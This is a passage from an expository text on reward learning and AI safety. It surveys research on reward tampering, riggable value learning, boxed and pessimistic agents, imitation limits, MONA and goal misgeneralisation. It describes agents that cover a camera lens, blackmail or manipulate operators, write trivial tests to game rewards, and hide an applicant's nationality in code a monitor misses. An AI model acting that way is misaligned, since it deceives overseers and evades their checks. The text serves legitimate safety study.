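where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount, here one half. The kitchen has a potential of 4 and the other rooms have 0. Whatever the agent gains by entering a room, it pays back on leaving, so over an endless path the added terms sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. All policies that start in the same place gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

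Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping preserves optimal behaviour in this way. They also proved that any other change to a reward function, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may alter the best policy unless we assume more about the environment.

Potential shaping lets one number be chosen freely for each state without changing behaviour. Behaviour also stays the same if reward is moved between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward, or if the reward changes for a move that can't happen, such as walking straight from the kitchen to the workshop. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts 15 dimensions of such changes for an environment with three states and two actions, where a reward function consists of only 18 numbers.

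Often this doesn't matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare what the evidence leaves open with what the application can tolerate. If $f(R)$ is the evidence that a reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ is what the designers want to compute from it, the ambiguity is harmless when

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

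A robot that acts in the same three rooms with the same discount can use either function in the table. But if someone adds a door between the kitchen and the workshop, the robot has no evidence about the value of that move. Even without the new door, a more short-sighted robot, for which each step counts a tenth as much as the one before, would choose wrongly if it used the second function. It would value a trip to the kitchen at $2-0.4=1.6$ and a trip to the workshop at 1, so it would wrongly prefer the kitchen.

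### What a person wants and how well they pursue it

The robot assumed that the expert was choosing well, but people often make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the ambiguity is much worse without this assumption. In their setup, the observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so more observation can't help.

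One model of a person combines a reward function $R$ with a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. An observer knows the behaviour $\pi$ and looks for a pair with $p(R)=\pi$. Suppose a man keeps saying he'll give up smoking but keeps lighting cigarettes. He may want to stop but lack willpower, or he may want to smoke and like to sound responsible. Three stranger pairs also fit his behaviour perfectly, and would fit anyone else's.

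| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the man |
|---|---|---|
| Produces his actual behaviour, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does, and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does, and always picks the worst option |

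Any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, since some planner would produce that behaviour from it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the observer to an agent whose reward channel may be corrupt in any way, so Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem applies here too.

The usual way out of a no-free-lunch theorem is to prefer simple explanations, as the universal prior does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. Start with the simplest pair that reproduces the man's behaviour. Applying its planner to its reward function gives his behaviour, and a few extra lines of code turn that into any of the pairs in the table. For example, the reward function in the second row only has to check whether an action is the one he would take. So if $K$ is the length of the shortest program for a pair,

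$$K(\text{degenerate pair})\le K(\text{simplest pair})+c$$

where $c$ is small in any reasonable programming language. (What makes a language reasonable is as unsettled here as it is for AIXI.) Reversing both the planner and the reward function of a pair also costs very little. If the man wants to stop smoking and pursues this imperfectly, an equally good fit says that he wants the opposite of everything he seems to want and pursues that perversely.

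These results show that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also needs the pair we would consider reasonable to be more complex. They argue for this but do not prove it. A reasonable pair has to specify exactly how biased people are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. Nobody has found a simple method for inferring preferences from behaviour, despite a very long search.

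One objection to this part of the argument is that the reasonable pair may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if people behave as they do *because* they have those desires and biases. We could explain the history of the universe with a single law stating that exactly this history happens, but the real laws of physics are presumably much shorter and produce the same events. If human behaviour is like this, a preference for simplicity would favour the reasonable pair. But a short program for someone's behaviour might not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function.

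The objection doesn't rule out the reversed pair either. If the reversal adds two bits to the description, the prior favours the reasonable pair by only 4 to 1, and no observation can improve those odds because both pairs predict the same behaviour. The observer would keep assigning a 20 per cent probability to the exact opposite of what the man wants.

### Assumptions about people

People regularly work out each other's desires and weaknesses, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think an agent with a few good ones could learn the rest from data. For instance, an agent might start by assuming that people are roughly rational with some random error, and then adjust its model of the planner to fit people's systematic mistakes.

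Knowing how a person reaches a decision might also help us infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, while Bob bets as if his were stronger. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win, judging by her cards. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and expect that he will, judging by his confidence. The call fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites here. If we could see that her decision depended on her cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But to see that, we would need to know which processes in her brain represent the cards.

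Assumptions about human psychology can therefore determine a goal where simplicity can't, but the inference is only as reliable as the assumptions. An agent with a false model of human error may become confident of the wrong goal, and more data of the same sort may not reveal the mistake.

### Treating means as ends

An observer can misread what a person values even if that person chooses perfectly. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may prefer the taste, or she may hate vegetables and eat them for her health. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens if a learned reward function mixes up what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else.

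Their example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. It then reaches an instrumental state, where the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state. Suppose $M$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. A round trip takes 102 steps on average, so an agent that keeps making the trip averages $(100-1)/102$, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays in the instrumental state gets the lowest possible average, −1 per step.

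Let $V_*(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning how much future reward it leads to, compared with the average, if the agent acts optimally. Marklund and colleagues consider a learned reward function that blends in a proportion $\beta$ of this value:

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta\,V_*$$

The instrumental state is one step from the goal, so its value is high. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental state has a value of about 97 and the goal about 99. Blending just 3 per cent of this value into the learned reward makes the reward for the instrumental state about 1.9 instead of −1. Staying there earns about 1.9 per step, while making the trip earns about 1.0, so the agent stays in the instrumental state forever and gets the worst possible result.

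Their first theorem shows that, however slight the blend, the agent ends up at −1 per step if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The theorem is about this three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some unrewarding state on the way to them is easy to stay in.

Marklund and colleagues also show how a blend of reward and value could arise. Developers often learn a reward function by asking people to compare two short clips of behaviour, assuming that people prefer the clip with more reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also consider how promising the situation is when the clip ends. If each comparison shows two single moves from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together, then with unlimited data the learned reward function is $V_*$ plus a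 constant. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

As evidence from a less artificial setting, Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They didn't run a new experiment, though, and they say their definition of a blend is probably too strict to hold exactly in real systems. Their model of human choice also assumes that people judge the value of each state correctly.

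Potential shaping explains why the agent is rewarded for staying on the ladder. An agent that received only the *change* in value at each step would gain from climbing, lose the same amount by climbing down, and get nothing for waiting at the top. The learned function rewards the agent repeatedly for being there. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of hand-written rewards to bonuses that are not potential-based. Researchers once rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to its destination but didn't take the reward back when it moved away, so it learned to ride in circles.

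### Choosing the answer

So far the learner has only observed. Now suppose that an agent must find out which of two equally likely goals, A and B, it has, and that it can influence the answer. If it learns that its goal is A, it can achieve something worth 10; if B, something worth 2. If it doesn't influence the answer, it therefore gets $\tfrac12\times10+\tfrac12\times2=6$ on average. If it can make the answer "A", and its learning process accepts that answer, it gets 10.

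Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process like this one riggable. They describe a learning process $\rho$ by the probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ it gives to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$. Averaging the reward functions with these probabilities gives

$$e_\rho(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

The process is unriggable if, at every point in the agent's life, the expected value of $e_\rho$ at the end is the same whatever policy the agent follows. The process in the example is riggable, because asking honestly leads on average to $\tfrac12A+\tfrac12B$, while arranging the answer leads to $A$. To be unriggable, it would have to ignore an answer that the agent had arranged. The odds would then stay even, and an agent that went on to pursue A would expect only $\tfrac12\times10=5$, assuming that pursuing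 A is worth nothing if its goal is really B. Asking honestly would still be worth 6, so it would be the better choice.

Unriggability extends Armstrong's earlier conservation of expected ethics, but it doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent's goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want whichever side it plays to lose. A White win and a Black win are each still the goal with probability one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is far easier than winning.

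Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change. If $\mu$ is an environment and $\eta$ is the rule that links environments to goals, then

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

They illustrate the difference with a child who will ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and follow the answer. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, because the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. But the choice of parent still determines the career when their answers would differ. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the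 father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues' main theorem gives a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of environments, that has the same expected reward function after every history and so the same optimal behaviour. But the equivalent process may involve goals nobody intended. For the child with independent parents, one such goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

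An agent with a riggable learning process may choose a policy that is certain to do worse than some alternative by every reward function it might learn, which an agent with an unriggable process never does. If arranging the answer "A" reduces the reward by 1 whichever goal is right, the agent in the example still arranges it, since 9 is more than 6. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to choose such a policy.

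They tested the child's problem on a small grid, where money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step carried a penalty of 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent remained evenly split between the goals. The comparison agent used a counterfactual rule, under which the right career was whatever the mother would say if asked. The table gives the value of each agent's learned behaviour, judged by the mother's answer.

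| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner expects | Ordinary learner gets | Counterfactual learner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner knows what its mother will say but walks over to hear it anyway, because only the spoken answer counts. In the second, it knows that both parents will say "doctor", so it avoids them and takes the money. In the third, it asks its father because he is nearer.

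The counterfactual rule works for any learning process, but designers who want to rule out rigging have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

### Compensating the agent

Designers who want to keep the power to change an agent's goal can try to make the agent indifferent to the change. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes several ways to do this. The most direct is to pay compensation. When the agent switches from reward function $R_1$ to $R_2$, it receives a one-off extra reward

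$$C=V_{R_1}-V_{R_2}$$

where $V_{R_1}$ is what it would have expected from carrying on with $R_1$, and $V_{R_2}$ is what it now expects from $R_2$. An agent that is pursuing goal A, worth 10, and then hears that its goal is B, worth 2, receives 8. It ends up with 10 whatever the answer, so it has no reason to arrange one.

A compensated agent wouldn't give up even 0.1 to find out which goal it has, whereas an honest value learner would give up something. It also doesn't prepare for a switch from A to B. Until the switch, it plans as though it would pursue A forever, and it might throw out tools that B requires because they are in the way. The method assumes that the agent can accurately predict what each goal is worth. If an error meant that it received 6 instead of 8, it would again prefer to hear "A". The agent wouldn't protect the arrangement either, because it would neither gain nor lose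 by deleting the compensation.

Other methods in the same paper avoid compensation by tying the reward to something the agent can't affect. In one example, a robot at a concert is meant to give wristbands to adults, and later earns reward at the bar for serving people who wear them. It gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. One method rewards it instead for serving people who *would* have a wristband if it had checked everybody's ID. This requires a suitable default policy, here checking every ID, although the robot doesn't have to follow it. Another method bases the reward for drinks only on the one per cent of guests whose ID a human checks at random. The robot can't tell in advance who will be checked, so it has to treat every guest properly. This requires a chance event that the robot can neither influence nor predict.

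### Feedback processes and reward channels

A value learner depends on its source of feedback much as AIXI depends on its reward channel. If its learning process is riggable, it arranges to get the answer "A" for the same reason that AIXI holds up a sheet of paper.

When the feedback is human behaviour, a system can influence the feedback by influencing the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product and concludes that they like it. The purchases fit one pair of planner and reward function in which the customers' desires have changed and they are satisfying them. They also fit another in which the desires are the same and the advertisements have overridden the customers' judgement. The system therefore can't tell from the purchases whether it has served its customers or manipulated them. Even if it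 gives the first explanation a low probability, it may still gain by manipulating people, provided the new desires are easy to satisfy and don't interfere much with the old ones.

Designers can remove a value learner's incentive to forge evidence by changing how it learns. If the learning process is uninfluenceable, the agent learns nothing about its goal from a forged answer, so it gains nothing by forging one. No change to AIXI's beliefs would have this effect, because AIXI counts a reward reading even when it knows the reading is false.

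AIXI can test the distal hypothesis against the proximal one by covering the lens, but a value learner has no such test for telling a person's desires from the reverse of those desires. To tell them apart, it has to rely on its designers' assumptions about people.

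## Can a reward maximiser be designed to gain nothing from tampering?

An agent may never find out whether its reward stands for the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera's lens, but this does no harm if the agent gains nothing by covering the lens. Cohen and colleagues' argument that an agent would tamper rests on six assumptions, so designers could leave the goal ambiguous and build an agent that violates one of them. Cohen and colleagues discuss several candidates, including agents that have short horizons, avoid risk or imitate people, and have concerns about each.

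### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, changed AIXI so that it would have no use for power over the outside world. They call the result BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It works in episodes:

1. An operator enters a sealed room that contains the computer, and the door locks. No information can leave while it is shut.
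2. The agent prints text on a screen. The operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this up to $m$ times.
3. If the operator presses the button to leave early, the computer first ends the episode by giving a reward of 0 for every remaining step.
4. Only then does the door open.

At step $j$ of episode $i$, the agent maximises

$$V=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}\Big]$$

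The sum of rewards ends before the operator can do anything outside, so an agent that persuaded the operator to seize a power station would gain no reward from it. This breaks the assumption that some course of action would give the agent lasting control over its reward, because no reward counts after the door opens. The short horizon also means that testing the proximal hypothesis is worthwhile only if the agent can recover any reward it gives up for the test within the same episode.

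AIXI explores by itself, which can be dangerous. BoMAI instead hands whole episodes to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator. Before each episode, it calculates how much it expects to learn about the world and the mentor by watching the mentor act. If this expected gain in information is $IG_i$, and $\eta$ is a constant, the mentor takes over with probability $p_i=\min\{1,\eta\,IG_i\}$. Cohen and colleagues prove that

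$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}p_i^2<\infty$$

The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. The mentor therefore takes over less and less often, though it may never stop entirely. If $p_i$ were $1/i$, for example, the mentor would handle about ten of the first 10,000 episodes.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Both theorems assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy. The agent therefore has to simulate entire worlds, so nobody could run it. The researchers expect it to do far better than any person, since people probably miss much of what their observations could teach them, but call this speculation.

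### Making the outside world expensive to model

The agent might still suspect that something outside could later alter the rewards stored in the computer. Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the prior. Each hypothesis is a program with an unlimited memory that it can use only between episodes and a second memory of $\ell$ cells, which is all it can use during an episode. The program's prior weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, six extra cells cut a program's weight by a factor of a million.

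A program in which rewards depend only on the room can stop simulating the outside world while the door is shut and simulate the missed events afterwards. If the rewards depend on what this episode's actions will cause outside, the program has to compute those events before it can output the rewards, which should take more cells. Cohen and colleagues' 2021 version also counts each doubling of the number of the program's internal states as one more cell.

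The safety result assumes that a hypothesis needs more memory than the true one if it predicts the agent's experience accurately enough and makes rewards depend on outside consequences of the current episode's actions. Given this assumption, as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless hypotheses approaches 1.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether larger environments take more memory to model, which is a looser version of the assumption. For each of ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard, they took the smallest neural network among the entries that scored above the median, and compared the width of its widest layer with the number of variables describing the task. The width was 8 for a pendulum with three variables and 1,600 for a walking robot with 24, but only 400 for an easier version of the walking task, also with 24 variables.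 They call the evidence preliminary. The assumption itself is about a room compared with the same room plus the world outside it, and they found no data on that kind of comparison.

The theorem doesn't establish when the agent becomes harmless. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn from mentor-led episodes that rewards stop when the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans for it. A harsher memory penalty may also slow learning, since the true hypothesis uses memory too and loses weight along with the others.

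The design has a serious drawback for long-term tasks. Suppose the operator wants a treatment that will take five years to test. The agent can print a proposal, but the operator has to score it before leaving the room. Someone can type in the results during a later episode, and the agent can learn from them, but the results can't change the reward for the episode that produced the proposal. The agent therefore has a reason to make its proposal convincing, but it has a reason to make it correct only if the operator can tell the difference.

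Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because a bad proposal is not a catastrophe and people can try again. The operator could ask in the next episode for the best argument that the proposal will fail. Two agents could also debate in the same room, knowing that both lose if the door opens early. More seriously, the agent might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside. They reply that the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

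### Judging plans by their worst case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, let the agent care about the distant future but change how it handles uncertainty. Their agent lists its world models from most to least probable and keeps those at the top until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the memory penalty.) If $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set it keeps, the agent follows the policy

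$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V_{\nu}^{\pi}(h)$$

where $V_{\nu}^{\pi}(h)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$ after history $h$.

Suppose the set contains both the distal and proximal hypotheses, and they are equally likely. The box shows 0.6 while the agent works, and covering the lens takes time away from that work. These invented numbers give the average reward per step.

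| Plan | If distal is true | If proximal is true | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the lens alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cover the lens for good | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Cover it briefly, then do whatever paid more | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

AIXI runs the brief test because it maximises expected reward. The pessimistic agent leaves the lens alone because any test might be a waste. Its refusal to test violates the assumption that the agent weighs the value of information as a rational planner would.

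An accident such as a fly on the lens could rule out the distal hypothesis and remove this protection. Cohen and Hutter's theorem is more general. Let $\mu$ be the true world and let $E$ be something that has never happened, such as the agent covering the lens. Among the agent's hypotheses is a world $\mu_E$ that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then pays 0 forever. This is much like the hell hypothesis that makes an agent with a dogmatic prior idle, but here it does useful work. No evidence can separate $\mu_E$ from $\mu$ until $E$ happens. If $\beta$ is high enough for $\mu_E$ to stay in the set, any plan that immediately causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses another plan, or asks a mentor if every plan is worth 0. As a result,

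$$P(\text{the agent never causes }E\text{ for the first time})\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the true world's prior weight and $c_E$ is the weight of $\mu_E$ relative to it. The designers don't have to describe $E$, or even be able to recognise it. It only has to be simple enough for the agent's world models to check whether it has happened.

The agent would learn little without a mentor, because pessimism makes it reluctant to try anything new. At each step, it samples one plausible world and one plausible model of the mentor, and estimates the reward it would get there by following the mentor. If that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor choose the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero and that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the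 mentor's. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, with a reward of 1, and tails, with a reward of 0.5, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

The guarantee depends on the mentor's conduct as well as the agent's. If the mentor ever covers the lens, that sets a precedent, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. Pessimism also discourages unprecedented actions whether they are harmful or beneficial, including trying a new cure.

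An agent pessimistic enough to be safe may be too pessimistic to do useful work. If $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee needs $\beta=0.99999999$, and the formula gives no guarantee at $\beta=0.99$. Yet when Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent would outperform people, they use one with $\beta=0.99$, which could exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real. They suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which would raise $w(\mu)$, the weight of the true world, but not $c_E$.

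They describe their argument about tampering as informal and say they have not settled the matter. Cohen later said on the Hear This Idea podcast that he had been trying to make pessimistic reinforcement learning work in practice and that it was tricky.

### Copying a person

An imitator predicts what a person would do in its position and does that, without pursuing reward in the world, so the assumption that the agent plans to gain reward doesn't hold. A perfect imitator would cover the lens only if the person would.

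*Open Problems with Myopia* considers an imitator that cares only about imitating well at the present step. Such an agent would never give someone a simple plan just to make that person easier to imitate later. But the paper warns that any imperfect imitation would be unsafe. The person also has to be safe to copy, because a system that copied a power-seeking agent step by step would seek power too.

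Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. They answer six opposing arguments, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator.

An agent that only imitates a person has little prospect of doing much better than that person. Designers therefore often let an agent pursue reward but restrict how far it can depart from an imitator, usually with a limit or penalty on KL divergence. Heavy-tailed errors in the reward can defeat such a penalty. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell describe another weakness, which comes from the imitator's uncertainty about what the person would do.

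Suppose the imitator $\rho$ is a Bayesian mixture of policies that the person might have, and it gives policy $\pi$ a weight of $w(\pi)$. The imitator then considers any sequence of actions at least $w(\pi)$ times as likely as $\pi$ does, so

$$KL(\pi\,\|\,\rho)\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{w(\pi)}$$

If $w(\pi)$ is $2^{-20}$, an agent can follow $\pi$ forever and its total divergence from the imitator will never exceed 20 bits. A limit of 0.01 bits per action would allow 20 bits after 2,000 actions. The total stops growing because the imitator counts each of the agent's actions as evidence that the person behaves this way.

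The person's past behaviour should be strong evidence against the policy "always maximise reward", but it isn't evidence against "behave normally until $E$ happens, then maximise reward" if $E$ has never happened. An agent can therefore wait for something unprecedented, or bring it about, and then pursue reward while staying close to what the imitator predicts. The limit can allow this even if the person would never do it, because it measures distance from the imitator.

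Cohen and his co-authors thought the systems of 2024 were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but they trained a language model with a limit of this kind and found evidence that the theory could plausibly matter in practice. They propose instead the rule "don't do anything I mightn't do", under which uncertainty about what the person would do tightens the limit instead of loosening it. That would make the agent more cautious in unfamiliar situations, where people might most want its help.

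### Approval instead of foresight

BoMAI gives up long-term tasks because its rewards can't depend on anything that happens after the episode. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose rewarding each action for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. In state $s$, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. An ordinary reinforcement learner would also add all its expected later rewards, but this agent ignores them and takes the future into account only through the overseer's approval.

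In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, adding an estimate of future value to the reward went badly because a far-sighted agent collected this bonus again at every step. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this problem. If the overseer's estimates were perfect, choosing the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and estimated future value would be the best long-term policy.

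Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacking from the multi-step kind, such as covering a camera now to collect false rewards later. They use causal influence diagrams to prove that their agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary learner has an incentive to control all of them. This weakens the assumption that an agent would lose little by running a test, because their agent still counts any immediate reward it loses by covering the lens but gives no weight to what it could do later with the answer.

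They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- *Writing tests.* A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward checked only whether the tests were valid, not whether they covered the problem.
- *Judging loans.* The same model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to accept it. A monitor looked for mentions of the applicant's nationality, which helped to predict the right answer.
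- *Moving blocks.* A simple agent on a grid earned reward for moving a block to a target while a camera watched. The designers wanted only one block moved.

The ordinary learner found a trick in each setting. It wrote tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. It hid the applicant's nationality in a code that the monitor missed, and it blocked the camera to score twice. The short-sighted agent did none of this. Over ten runs of the programming task with each method, it earned less measured reward than the ordinary learner but did much better on high-quality tests that neither had seen. All three settings are small, and the two with language models last only two steps, so the results show that the method can work but not how it would perform on long real-world tasks.

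The overseer only had to see no particular merit in the actions that set up the tricks. It didn't have to recognise the tricks themselves. Farquhar and colleagues found that even noisy approval could work well. But the tricks could return if approval depended on what happened after an action, because the agent could earn approval by arranging a false result. The overseer therefore has to judge an action before seeing its outcome.

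The agent can still deceive the overseer within a single step, for example by flattering them. It can also behave badly for reasons that don't come from this training. And it loses the ability to discover good strategies that nobody understands in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players but later proved brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for current systems, because the risks from those systems were limited. They meant it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

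### A predictor that doesn't act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes building a system with no reward to pursue in the world. This "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. The system could help people do research and act as a guardrail by estimating the risk of actions that another AI proposes. This design breaks the assumption that the agent plans under uncertainty to reach a goal, but the system would not act on its own.

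Predicting accurately is different from acting to make one's predictions accurate. Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker would replace the world with an endless row of zeros because it chooses actions that make prediction easier. Cohen and colleagues describe a version of BoMAI that gets no reward and tries to print text that helps the operator make accurate forecasts. They warn that without the sealed room, this version would have a reason to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster. A Scientist AI would need training that never favours an answer because of the answer's effect on the world. This is hard to ensure if people act on the AI's answers and the results become new training data.

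Users could also turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve some goal and having a machine carry out the answer. They would have an incentive to, because an AI that only answers questions leaves the rest of the work to people.

The ambiguity between the box and the camera also remains, although the predictor has no reason to exploit it. A system that has learned from camera readings may answer a question about the box by predicting what the camera will show. If it is used as a guardrail, it might estimate the probability that someone will *report* harm, when its designers want the probability that harm will occur. It would then approve an action that harms people and also stops them from reporting it. A reward-seeking agent under its supervision would have a reason to look for such actions.

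## Do trained AI systems pursue their reward?

AIXI pursues reward because its formula ranks actions by their expected reward. A trained network contains no such formula. Its developers use rewards to adjust its weights, the huge number of values that shape its behaviour. Whether the trained network seeks reward depends on what those adjustments produced.

### What reward does during training

REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, shows where reward enters. Suppose a network with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, and a reward $r$ follows. The method compares $r$ with a baseline $b$, such as a running average of recent rewards, and changes the weights by

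$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The last factor is the direction in which the weights have to move to make that action more likely. If the baseline is 0.6 and the reward is 1, the network becomes more likely to act the same way in similar situations. If the reward is 0.3, it becomes less likely to.

During training, the reward only sets the size and direction of changes to the network's weights. The network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input, and it can keep acting without any reward after training. AIXI's formula, by contrast, compares actions by the total reward expected from each.

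Alex Turner drew a strong conclusion from this difference in 2022: "reward is not the optimization target". In one example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so the updates strengthen whatever led it to recognise the rubbish and carry it to the bin. The robot may later work out that the button changes its weights. Turner argues that this knowledge gives it no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. A robot that cares about tidy rooms can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish, which gives it a reason not to.

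Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, it need not produce agents that want high reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. He adds that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet most people don't want descendants above all else.

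AIXI faces the same kind of ambiguity between the distal and proximal hypotheses, but it keeps both and has a reason to test them. According to Turner, a trained network may end up with one of the candidates and never look for the others.

Turner agrees that AIXI maximises reward, and that it would kill people and take over its reward channel unless the reward were something like a constant. But he denies that real trained systems approach AIXI as a limit. His dispute with Cohen is therefore about whether trained systems resemble AIXI, not about AIXI's mathematics.

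He also limits his claim to methods such as REINFORCE, which shape behaviour directly, and is less sure about systems that rely heavily on searching through plans as they run. He expects even agents trained with methods like REINFORCE to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward. In 2025 he added that he had overlooked pretraining. Pretraining exposes a language model to a lot of text about tests, graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward may already be present for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

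### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of a network learning the wrong goal comes from a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent on a video game in which it earned reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. It could play the game well, but it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

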